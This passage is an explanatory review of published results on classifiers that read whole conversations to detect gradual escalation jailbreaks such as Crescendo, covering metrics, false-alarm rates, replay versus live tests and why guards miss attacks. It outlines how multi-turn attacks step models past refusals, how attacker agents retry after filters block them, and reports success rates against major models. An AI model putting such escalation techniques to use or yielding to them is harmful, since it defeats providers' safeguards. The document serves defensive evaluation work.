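# How well conversation-aware classifiers detect gradual escalation attacks: the published results

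## What is a gradual escalation attack, and why might a filter need the whole conversation?

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, including requests for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Because refusal training sometimes fails, many providers add a safety classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a piece of text is to break the provider's rules. A classifier placed before the chat model checks what the user sends, and one placed after it checks the reply. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the message or replace the reply with a refusal.

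In message-level screening, the simplest arrangement, a classifier scores each message without seeing the rest of the dialogue. This suits attacks that put the whole harmful request in one message. In a gradual escalation attack, the attacker moves towards the forbidden request over several turns, in steps small enough that no single message looks dangerous. The best-known example is Crescendo. Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* as a series of innocuous-looking questions that build on the model's own replies. A conversation-aware classifier is meant to catch such attacks by scoring the current point in a dialogue based on earlier turns as well as the latest message.

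### What the classifier receives

Suppose a publisher runs a chat assistant for its detective novels and forbids it to give away endings. A user asks who is staying at the country house in one of the books, and the assistant lists six guests. The user asks which of them were still there after the storm closed the road, and the assistant names four. The user asks which of the four have an alibi by the middle of the book, and the assistant says two do. The user then asks whether the two without an alibi both return in the sequel, and the assistant says only the doctor does. The fifth message is "Why not the other one?", and the assistant answers that Mrs Vane is serving a life sentence by then.

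The user never asks who the murderer is, and the last of the five messages does not mention a crime. Anyone who reads the messages in order can see a process of elimination. Whether a classifier can detect that process depends on how much of the conversation it receives.

| Input at the fifth turn | What it contains | What a classifier could pick up |
|---|---|---|
| The latest message | "Why not the other one?" | Nothing |
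| The last two user messages and the reply between them | Two characters, a sequel, one of them absent | Very little, since the alibis are out of view |
| The whole dialogue up to the fifth message | Guests, storm, alibis, sequel | The narrowing of suspects, before the assistant answers |
| The fifth message with its reply | A character missing from the sequel because she is in prison | Most of the spoiler, but only once the reply exists |

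A system can also combine these inputs and pass on the whole dialogue together with the new reply.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) represents a conversation as a sequence C = (x₁, x₂, …, x_T), in which each x is one message with its role, user or assistant. The dialogue about the novel, for example, has ten entries. Message-level screening computes a score from the current entry x_t. A windowed classifier uses the last few entries, and a full-history classifier uses everything from x₁ to x_t. The paper's main task is to estimate Pr(y = 1 | C), the probability that a finished conversation C is a jailbreak. This estimate can draw on messages that came after the harmful reply, which a filter acting during the conversation does not have. For such filters, the paper adds a risk score at every turn and treats earlier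 detection as better.

In some datasets, the label y is 1 whenever the user attempts a jailbreak, while in others it is 1 only when the assistant produces the forbidden content. If the assistant had declined to explain Mrs Vane's absence, the conversation would count as a jailbreak under the first definition and as safe under the second.

According to *TRACE* (2026), the original release of Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier from Meta, scores individual messages. *TRACE* adapts the classifier without changing its weights. After each reply from the target model, the adapted version receives the full conversation and an instruction to consider where the user's requests are heading. If it flags the reply, a generic refusal replaces it. Because the adaptation changes both the instruction and the amount of text, any gain may not come from the earlier turns alone.

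*THRD* (2026), a defence that requires no training, examines the conversation's form (such as a role-play set-up), whether the topic is moving towards sensitive ground, and whether earlier turns already form a path to a harmful goal. It also scores the replies, because language models recognise harmful content better when they assess text than when they write it. A reply that only partly helps the user seldom breaks a rule on its own, so *THRD* uses it to raise the risk score at the next turn. This avoids the overhead of generating and then filtering a reply within one turn, but the partly helpful reply still reaches the user.

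Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo by hand on Google's Gemini service, and in two of ten tasks an output filter acted after the model had complied. They recommend filtering both input and output as one mitigation, but warn that some categories, including misinformation, are hard for any filter to recognise.

Earlier turns can also mislead a filter, because a book club member who has finished the novel might ask the same five questions in the same order. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) shows that a detector's measured performance can depend heavily on the harmless conversations in the test. It examines gradient-based detectors, which compute how an input would shift the target model's parameters and compare the direction of that shift with a fixed direction for unsafe prompts. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation)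 at separating human-written multi-turn jailbreaks from synthetic harmless conversations. When the harmless conversations were realistic, a window of one turn separated the two groups best, and longer windows made the result worse. The method began as a detector for single prompts, so the finding may not apply to classifiers that learn from whole dialogues, but it is a good reason not to assume that more history helps.

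### Attackers that react and attackers that tune

A person can carry out a gradual escalation attack by hand, but to run many of them, researchers use attacker agents, which are language models that write the attacking turns and react to the target's replies. Russinovich and colleagues built one for Crescendo using GPT-4. After each reply it wrote the next question, while other GPT-4 calls judged whether the target had refused and how far the attack had got. Reacting to the target's replies makes a difference. Questions that had worked on one model still worked for most tasks when sent unchanged to another, but questions written for the new target did better.

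Some automated attacks adapt less to the conversation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks under equal conditions, distinguishes prompts that the attacker plans before the conversation from prompts that the attacker writes in response to it. Of the five attacks it compares, Crescendo and X-Teaming generate prompts during the conversation. The other three follow a planned sequence, though they can revise a message that fails.

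Zhang and colleagues use the word "adaptive" for attacks that respond to the target model, as does Amy Chang, who heads AI threat research at Cisco, in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. This usage is confusing when testing a classifier, because an attacker agent can change its approach after every refusal without any information about the classifier that scores the conversation. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the attacker has no access to safety classifiers. Such an attack is non-adaptive with respect to the classifier, even if it adapts well to the chat model. It becomes adaptive to the classifier only when someone uses that classifier's verdicts to find versions that get through.

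A classifier that does well against non-adaptive attacks would therefore probably do worse against an attacker who had studied it. The distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks is a little less clear in a live test, where the classifier can block a turn while the attack is running. When a content filter blocks a question, the Crescendo tool responds as it would to a refusal, by withdrawing the question and trying another, up to a limit of ten. The attacker learns something about the filter from each block, though much less than from systematic tuning.

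### How often the attacks succeed against the models alone

In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in 1,456 conversations, across all the models. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtained the harmful answer, ranged across models from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

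| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

A model that refuses nearly every forbidden request in a single message may still comply over a longer conversation. Amazon's three Nova models, however, did worse on single prompts than on multi-turn attacks, and SC Media notes that they were the only ones to do so.

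Conley and Chang count success per attack, and conversations average about 4.8 attacks, so Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% is not the share of conversations in which an attack succeeded. If each of its conversations held the average number of attacks, that share could be anywhere from about 8% to about 38%. The report's margins of error may also be too narrow, because they treat each attack as a separate trial, and attacks in the same conversation may tend to succeed or fail together.

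The gap between the two columns also doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. The Cisco team chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, and Conley and Chang describe the design as comparative rather than causal. Gradual escalation, represented by the Crescendo family, is only one of the five multi-turn strategies they analyse, and it had the lowest average success rate, 20.04%, against 29.89% for role-play. The headline range therefore describes multi-turn attacks in general.

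Most importantly, these figures are for base models. Conley and Chang exclude the content filters and system prompts of deployed products, so their results don't measure what a classifier adds, whether it scores single messages or whole conversations. Cisco concludes from the results that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as runtime guardrails and monitoring. That may well be right, but the study did not test it, and Cisco sells a product of this kind. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

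Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. When Zhang and colleagues held the number of turns, retries and sampled strategies fixed, some attacks lost much of their advantage. Switching the judge, the model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful, also changed the results substantially. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, shows the same effect. In its most generous setting, the success rate on every target model was above 88% with Llama Guard as the judge and above 78% with GPT-4o-mini. Llama Guard only scored the replies in that test and did not filter the attacks.

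Concern about multi-turn attacks predates these benchmarks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) reports attacks by experienced human red-teamers at the data company Scale AI. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They targeted four defences meant to make a model itself harder to jailbreak, all on a small Llama 3 model. Up to three people tried each forbidden request in turn, with up to 30 minutes each. They succeeded on more than 70% of requests, while the success rates previously reported for these defences under automated single-turn attacks were in single digits. Of the successful human attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn.

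Li and colleagues ran both human and automated attacks on three defences, and the humans beat a combination of six automated methods by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. They urge caution about this comparison because the two set-ups differ. The humans had several turns as well as human ingenuity, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Like the Cisco study, it left out guard models, so it measures how well the models resist attacks without a separate classifier.

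The study also produced a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of about 5.4 prompts each. Testers can use these realistic attacks to evaluate classifiers, but the dataset has two limitations. It contains only successful jailbreaks, so a tester can measure how many attacks a classifier catches but needs harmless conversations from elsewhere to count false alarms. Li and colleagues also did not publicly release the full set of model replies. To test a classifier that scores the prompt and response together, a tester must first generate new replies, and a different model may not answer as the original did.

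## How is a gain over message-level screening measured?

To measure how much a classifier gains from seeing the rest of the dialogue, a tester needs attack conversations, harmless conversations and a rule that turns scores into verdicts. Suppose a test set contains 200 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, and a classifier flags 180 of the attacks and 24 of the harmless conversations. These counts are enough to calculate four of the usual measures.

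| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attack conversations that the classifier flags | 180 of 200, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags | 24 of 800, or 3% |
| Precision | Share of flagged conversations that are attacks | 180 of 204, or 88.2% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R) | 0.89 |

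All four of these measures depend on the threshold. AUROC, which does not, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation. For example, if three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless conversations score 0.6 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

A filter can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose every attack scores higher than 95% of harmless conversations but lower than the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, yet a provider that tolerates a false-positive rate of only 1% has to set the threshold above all the attacks, and so catches none. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in some single-prompt detectors, which had a high AUROC but low recall on particular families of attack.

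They also found that thresholds transfer poorly from one kind of harmless text to another. They set thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on curated instructions, then ran the detectors on real user prompts from the ToxicChat dataset. The false-positive rate of one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. A published false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of the rate on conversations unlike those in the test. Two classifiers are easiest to compare when both have the same false-positive rate on the same harmless conversations.

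Attack success rate measures the whole guarded system. If attackers make 50 attempts on a chatbot and obtain the harmful answer in six, the rate is 12%. The measured rate also depends on the judge's accuracy. The ensemble of judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, a true success rate of 10% would be measured as 42.5%. If a better defence halved the true rate to 5%, the measured rate would fall only to 40.2%. The benchmark's documentation warns against reading its absolute rates as precise, though it describes the judges as stable enough for relative grades.

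### From message scores to a verdict on the conversation

Message-level screening scores each message, but recall and the false-positive rate are calculated from one verdict per conversation. The any-turn rule flags a conversation if at least one turn exceeds the threshold. A majority rule flags it if more than half of the turns do, and a last-turn rule uses only the final turn's score.

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, all ten messages in a harmless conversation pass with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%. The any-turn rule therefore flags the other 9.6% of such conversations, and 26% of harmless conversations with thirty messages. To get back to 1% for ten messages, the classifier could flag only about 0.1% of harmless messages. That requires a higher threshold, which usually lowers recall.

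Real errors are probably not independent. A toxicology student may set off the filter several times in one conversation, while someone asking about roses never does. When errors cluster like this, the false-positive rate for ten-message conversations lies between 1% and 9.6%.

The majority rule almost eliminates false positives, since six independent errors in ten messages are extremely unlikely, but it also misses most gradual escalation attacks, in which only the last few turns may look suspicious. The last-turn rule keeps the false-positive rate at 1%, but a message filter that uses it will miss any attack that ends with a harmless message, such as a thank-you.

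*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* reports a similar trade-off, but its votes came from three analyses of the whole conversation rather than from separate turns. A Llama 3.3 model assessed the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak patterns. When one positive analysis was enough to flag the conversation, recall was 47.1% and the false-positive rate was 5.8%. When two were required, recall fell to 37.0% and the false-positive rate to 3.2%.

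Designers of a deployed system are not entirely free to choose the rule, because a filter that can block any message effectively follows the any-turn rule. The same applies to a conversation-aware classifier that scores the dialogue after every turn. The paper's own hierarchical detector, which encodes turns separately and then relates them to each other, classifies the conversation only once, at the end. It therefore has one chance to raise a false alarm, while a message filter under the any-turn rule has one chance per message. Comparing the two would mix the benefit of context with the benefit of making only one classification.

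### False alarms when attacks are rare

Test sets contain a far larger share of attacks than a provider would expect in ordinary traffic. This doesn't affect recall, which is calculated only from attacks, or the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from harmless examples. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) makes this point about detectors of prompt injection (malicious instructions in the text that a model processes). Precision and F1 depend on both groups, so they change a great deal with the share of attacks.

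Suppose a provider runs the classifier with 90% recall and a 3% false-positive rate on 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 90 attacks and wrongly flags about 2,997 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. Only 90 of the 3,087 flagged conversations are attacks, so precision is 2.9%. The table shows the same classifier with different shares of attacks.

| Attacks per 100,000 conversations | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
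|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,700 | 37,530 | 1,749 | 95.5% | 0.93 |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,400 | 88.2% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2,970 | 23.3% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 90 | 2,997 | 2.9% | 0.06 |

The top row has the same share of attacks as the hierarchical detector's benchmark, 41.7%. The second row's share is close to that of the test set in *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which has 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. The paper's detector, also called DeepContext, had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.86, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3.5%. With one attack per thousand conversations, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 2%.

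The rate of one attack per thousand is an assumption. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deepfake fraud, notes that base rates are rarely known precisely and recommends reporting precision across a plausible range. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If attacks are ten times rarer, the defence must wrongly intervene in only 0.1% of harmless interactions to reach about the same precision.

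The harm from low precision depends on what an alarm triggers. Three thousand false alarms in 100,000 conversations may be acceptable if each one only starts a second, slower check. If each alarm ends the conversation, the system wrongly cuts off 3% of harmless conversations.

A high share of attacks can also give a classifier without any skill a respectable F1 score. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) reports that one of its classifiers flagged every conversation in a multi-turn test under the any-turn rule. Because 63.39% of the conversations were attacks, its accuracy was also 63.39%, and its F1 works out to 0.78. On the hierarchical detector's benchmark, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.59. A Llama 3.3 model that received the four most recent turns scored only 0.51 there, but it flagged just 3.4% of harmless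 conversations and would be the more usable filter. F1 scores from different test sets can't be compared, and scores from the same test set need to be read alongside the false-positive rate.

### What the classifier is compared with

The cleanest way to measure the value of earlier turns is to run one classifier twice, with and without them. Qiu and Li do this with a detector that converts text into a vector and checks whether it lies closer to typical harmful or typical harmless examples. They keep the detector, threshold and any-turn rule fixed and change only the input, which is either the current user message or all the user's messages so far.

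Qiu and Li chose their threshold on attacks written as one complete prompt. The accumulated messages probably resemble such a prompt more than a single message does, so even in this design the fixed threshold may favour the version with history. Choosing a separate threshold for each version, at the same false-positive rate, would remove this possible bias.

Papers that introduce a new detector often compare it with other products. Albrethsen and colleagues at the company Highflame tested DeepContext against nine alternatives, including cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. This kind of test shows which product did best on a particular set of conversations, but not why. DeepContext carries a memory from turn to turn, but it also had its own training set of 437,058 conversations, and three of the collections in that set also supplied test examples. Albrethsen and colleagues kept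 the test examples themselves out of the training set, but the detector may still have benefited from training on conversations in the same style.

Not all the alternatives used message-level screening. Albrethsen and colleagues ran four language models on both the full conversation and a sliding window of five, and the main results use the window scores. For those four, the published gap is the difference between two ways of using context.

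In a third design, people attack a guarded system, as they have in Anthropic's tests of its classifiers. Because the result reflects every defense, including the model's own refusals, this test is the most realistic of these designs, but its result is the hardest to attribute to any one component. Testers need a similar group of people to attack the same model without the classifier to measure the classifier's effect. They need another such group to attack a version with message-level screening to measure the effect of using earlier turns.

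Human tests are expensive, which limits the number of attempts and therefore the precision of the results. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Attempts by the same person are not independent, so that upper bound is higher when testers make several attempts each.

### Replay tests and live tests

In a replay test, the classifier scores recorded conversations that its decisions cannot change. Every classifier scores the same conversations, and the tester can easily add thousands of harmless ones. In a live test, the attacker has to respond when the classifier blocks something.

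If a classifier has 90% recall on a replay, the attack success rate could still be much lower or much higher than 10%. It can be lower because the chat model refuses many of the requests that the classifier misses. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sent 600 prompts from ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, to a small Llama 3 model with Llama Guard screening the input. Llama Guard let 96.7% of the prompts through, but only 22.0% of the attacks succeeded.

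The share of attacks a guard misses can differ greatly from the share that succeed. Llama Guard missed almost every attack, yet 78% of the attacks failed. The success rate without any guard was 22.7%, so nearly all the protection came from the model. Tehabsim and colleagues interpret their own detectors' recall as attack prompts detected, not as harmful outputs prevented.

Attacks could succeed more often than the replay suggests because a blocked attacker can try again. If a filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker with ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. The recording contains no such retries because nothing was blocked in the original conversation.

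A replay can also count detections that come too late. If the assistant gives the harmful answer at turn four and the classifier flags the conversation at turn six, the replay counts a detection, but in a live system the attacker would already have the answer.

Some tests mix the two designs. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the ActorAttack prompts stayed the same for every guard, but the target model generated new replies. Other attacks in the benchmark rewrote their prompts in response to the guarded system. The meaning of the survey's "pass guardrail rate" also depends on the filter's position. For an input filter, it is the share of malicious requests that get through, however the model responds. For an output filter, it counts harmful replies that get through, and in the published results it equals the attack success rate.

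### How early the alarm comes

Mean turns to detection is the average turn at which a classifier first flags an attack. If it flags three attacks at turns two, four and six, the mean is four. An earlier alarm leaves less time for harm, but a lower mean doesn't always mean the classifier is better. The average usually includes only detected attacks, so a classifier can lower its mean by missing the difficult ones.

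A hypothetical test set has ten attacks of eight turns each, five obvious and five subtle. Classifier A flags the obvious ones at turn two and the subtle ones at turn eight, so its mean detection turn is five. Classifier B flags the obvious ones at turn two and misses the rest, so its mean is two among the attacks it catches. B looks much faster, although it catches no attack earlier than A does.

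Missed attacks seem to have lowered the mean number of turns to detection in the DeepContext test. Qwen3Guard, an openly available safety classifier, had the lowest mean at 3.12 turns, against 4.24 for DeepContext, but its recall was 0.36, against 0.83. Albrethsen and colleagues say Qwen3Guard mostly detected obvious attacks, which artificially lowered its average. False alarms can distort the measure too, because a classifier that flags every conversation at the first message gets a perfect mean of one turn.

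*SpecGuard* (2026) instead reports the share of attack dialogues a detector has caught by the midpoint and by the final turn, which keeps missed attacks in the calculation. In the example above, both classifiers have caught 50% by the midpoint, but by the final turn A has caught 100% and B is still at 50%.

The measured detection delay also depends on where the count starts. If an attack opens with six turns of genuine small talk, a detector can't reasonably be expected to flag it at turn two. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) labels the turn at which the adversarial pattern begins in each attack in its benchmark, CRA-Bench, so testers can measure the delay from that turn.

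### Attempted and successful jailbreaks

Datasets also differ in whether they label all attempted jailbreaks as attacks or only successful ones. Suppose 100 conversations each contain a jailbreak attempt, and 30 of the attempts succeed. If only successes are labeled as attacks, the other 70 conversations are either dropped from the test set or counted as safe. If they are counted as safe, a classifier that flags all 100 conversations has a precision of 30%, compared with 100% when every attempt is labeled as an attack.

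The type of label also affects which inputs help a classifier. With success labels, a classifier that receives the assistant's replies can do well by recognising a harmful answer, without inferring what the user intended. With attempt labels, it has to judge the user's intention, sometimes from a conversation in which the assistant never said anything wrong. Qiu and Li's multi-turn data contains only the user's messages, so its labels describe what the user was trying to get.

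*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) measures a monitor's recall only over conversations in which the jailbreak succeeded. This makes sense if the aim is to catch real harm, but it makes the test set depend on one chat model. A model that refuses more requests leaves fewer positive cases, and those may be subtler. The result also depends on the judge that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded, which was Llama Guard 3, with human checks on a subset. A monitor with the same weaknesses as the judge would score too high, because attacks that both miss would not count as successes.

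The hierarchical detector's training and test sets use different definitions of a jailbreak. In training, a conversation counted as a jailbreak only if the assistant had produced harmful content. The test set keeps the definitions of its source datasets, some of which count attempts as jailbreaks. Some of the detector's apparent errors may therefore result from this difference in definitions.

Mishra and colleagues define their target more narrowly. The conversation as a whole has to violate the policy, every turn has to score below the alarm threshold on its own, and a score that takes the history into account has to exceed its threshold. This describes the problem with gradual escalation attacks well. But if a test set followed the definition strictly, message-level screening at that threshold would have a recall of zero by construction. The gain from adding context would then equal the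 conversation-aware classifier's recall, and it would not show how many real attacks are of this kind.

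## What does the same classifier gain by reading earlier turns?

At least six tests published in 2025 and 2026 keep a detector fixed and change only how much earlier text it reads. Four compare the latest turn alone with more of the conversation, and two compare a shorter history with a longer one. The results conflict. Qiu and Li's test of their detector, JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference), shows the clearest gain, mostly through fewer false alarms.

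### Fewer false alarms with the user's history

Qiu and Li fine-tuned JDPI's encoder, the model that turns text into vectors, on pairs of examples, so that two harmful texts end up close together, as do two harmless ones, while a harmful and a harmless text end up far apart. They then sorted the examples of each kind into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, roughly a typical example. For a new text, JDPI measures the distance d_h to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance d_b to the nearest harmless one, and converts the two into a score:

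p = exp(−d_h/T) / (exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T))

The temperature T controls how strongly a difference between the distances affects the score. If d_h is 0.2, d_b is 0.6 and T is 0.3, the score is 0.79. JDPI flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Qiu and Li compare JDPI with a conventional classifier that receives the same vectors but learns a weight for each number in them.

The test conversations come from TomGibbs, a 2024 dataset of multi-turn jailbreaks. Its attacks spread an instruction over several user messages and disguise some of the words with a substitution cipher. They differ from Crescendo attacks in this way, but both hide the goal from anyone who reads a single message. About half of the harmless conversations are ordinary. The others, labeled semi-benign, use harmful or toxic words for a harmless purpose.

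| Input to JDPI | Accuracy | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user message | 77.23% | 36 of 568 (6.34%) | 168 of 328 (51.22%) |
| All user messages so far | 89.29% | 24 of 568 (4.23%) | 72 of 328 (21.95%) |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Qiu and Li report for a test set of 896 conversations. With the conversation history, JDPI caught 12 more attacks and wrongly flagged 96 fewer harmless conversations, so 96 of its 108 additional correct classifications were avoided false alarms.

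All the counts in the table are divisible by four, so the percentages would also fit a sample of 142 attacks and 82 harmless conversations. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The dataset has groups of conversations with the same goal, and closely related ones probably received the same verdict. If so, the test provides less independent evidence than 896 unrelated conversations would.

When JDPI read one message at a time, it flagged 48 of the 168 ordinary conversations and 120 of the 160 semi-benign ones, which are harmless but contain alarming vocabulary. When it also read the earlier messages, it flagged none of the ordinary conversations but still flagged 72 (45%) of the semi-benign ones. Both versions receive the same text at the first message, so all 48 false alarms on ordinary conversations must have come from later messages that looked harmful out of context.

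Some of the gain may come from the thresholds, which Qiu and Li set on complete prompts. The comparison classifier was right on 95.31% of such prompts, but in the replay it flagged everything, with or without the history. Its threshold clearly did not suit dialogues, and JDPI's threshold may also have been a poor fit for single messages.

Qiu and Li also tested six successive versions of the encoder. With the earliest, both detectors flagged everything. With each of the other five, the history raised JDPI's accuracy by between 8.9 and 12.6 percentage points and lowered its false-positive rate by between 9.8 and 32.9 points. JDPI missed fewer attacks with the history in three of these versions and more in two. The comparison classifier flagged everything in all but one version. In that version, the history cut the classifier's false-positive rate from 80.49% to 30.49% but raised the number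 of attacks it missed from 0 to 11. These results look like fairly good evidence that the history reduces false alarms on these conversations, but not that it improves recall.

### Guards that do no better with the full dialogue

Albrethsen and colleagues found no benefit from a longer history in their comparison of five-turn windows with full dialogues for four language-model guards.

| Guard | F1, last five turns | F1, full dialogue |
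|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

With the full dialogue, Llama Guard 4 did only moderately better than a guard that flagged every conversation, which would have an F1 of 0.34 on this test set. The results do not show whether guards should ignore the history, because the five-turn window also contains earlier turns. The comparison gives only F1 for the full dialogue, so it is unclear whether the guards missed more attacks or raised more false alarms.

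The harmless conversations have a median of four turns, so the two inputs should be identical for at least half of them. The attacks have a median of seven turns. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from longer conversations, a larger share of which are attacks. In these longer conversations, the window leaves out the opening, which is often the most innocent part.

Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the result to dilution, meaning that as harmless text accumulates, the signs of an attack make up a shrinking share of what the guard reads. They have an interest in this explanation, since they designed their own detector to avoid the problem. They do not recommend short windows as a remedy, because an attacker can spread an attack over more turns than the window covers.

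Input formatting could be another explanation, if a guard expects each message in its own turn but receives several run together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested this for Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard by rescoring a sample with every message in a separate turn. The AUROC changed by less than 0.02 in either direction. This makes a formatting problem less likely, but it is only indirect evidence about escalation because the attacks were prompt injections and harmful tasks broken into parts.

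### How harmless text dilutes the signal

Dilution is easiest to see in a detector that averages. If one turn in ten shows signs of an attack, it gets only a tenth of the weight in the average. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* measures the effect by changing how its hierarchical detector relates the turns. The full version uses attention, which learns which turns and words to weigh most heavily, while the simpler version averages the turn vectors.

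Averaging reduced recall from 92.06% to 75.56% and raised the false-positive rate from 2.82% to 4.62%. On the 14,038 test conversations, that is about 966 more missed jailbreaks and 147 more false alarms. Both versions read the same turns, so the difference came from how the detector combined them.

Two further versions each kept half of the attention mechanism. A detector that could look up individual words in any turn, but could not relate the turns to each other, had a recall of 78.30%. One that could relate the turns but not look up words had a recall of 90.76%, but its false-positive rate was 5.08%. Evidently, the detector found most of the attacks by relating the turns, and checking the wording helped it avoid flagging harmless conversations that were structured like attacks.

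Language-model guards use attention, but they can still miss a small amount of harmful text in a long input. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) asked models to pick out harmful sentences and added more harmless ones while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. Llama 3's recall and precision for the harmful sentences both fell on three datasets.

Adding harmless sentences shrinks the harmful share of a text, but it also makes the text longer, and length alone might confuse a model. *LongGuard* (2026) separates these effects with two tests. One surrounds a short harmful text with neutral filler. The other repeats the harmful text until the input is just as long, without shrinking the harmful share. A guard that fails only the filler test suffers from dilution, while one that fails both has trouble with length itself. Albrethsen and colleagues' comparison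 has no such control. Dilution is a plausible explanation for their result, but the length of the dialogues may have contributed.

### How a Crescendo conversation makes the answer look harmless

Unlike neutral filler, the earlier turns of a gradual escalation attack are meant to make the final request seem like a natural continuation. They may therefore both surround the harmful text and change how a model interprets it. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for this effect inside the target model.

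A language model computes a vector, or representation, for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on these vectors to distinguish the tokens of harmful replies from those of harmless ones. They used 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind for training, and the probe was more than 99% accurate on unseen single-turn exchanges.

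They then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful reply unchanged and varied how many of the latest turns came before it. As they added turns, the share of the reply's tokens that the probe classed as harmful tended to fall. The drop was usually sharpest between one turn and two, though one of the five attacks did not follow this pattern. Given the whole conversation, the probe rated the reply as more harmless than harmful. When they kept the same reply but replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the harmful share rose considerably.

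The effect appeared in both Llama 3 and a version of it trained with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's processing when harmful content appears. Circuit breakers had reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% against the original model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested which part of the conversation was responsible. Pasting the whole history into a single user message made almost no difference, so the model does not seem to give the text more weight because it wrote some of it. Hiding the model's earlier replies raised the harmful share in some attacks but barely changed it in others, probably because the user's questions were enough to make the answer look harmless in those cases.

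This result calls for caution because the probe was never given a harmless multi-turn conversation, and a probe that classed all long dialogues as harmless would produce the same downward curve. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness between its training data and the Crescendo conversations. They also studied the target model rather than a safety classifier. A guard built on a similar language model and trained mainly on single exchanges could have the same weakness. If so, training it on whole conversations would be a more natural remedy than withholding the history.

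### Gradient-based detection with windows of different lengths

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* compares input lengths in the most detail. It adapts GradSafe, which pairs each prompt with a compliant opening word and computes the resulting gradient (the shift in the model's parameters). GradSafe then scores the prompt by the cosine similarity between that gradient and the reference direction for unsafe prompts.

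To apply GradSafe to a dialogue, the study slides a window of W user messages along the conversation and keeps the highest score:

S_W = max over t of S(x_{t−W+1}, …, x_t)

At W = 1, the detector scores each message alone. A separate version joins all the user messages and scores them once. None of the versions reads the assistant's replies, because the aim is to stop an attack before the model answers.

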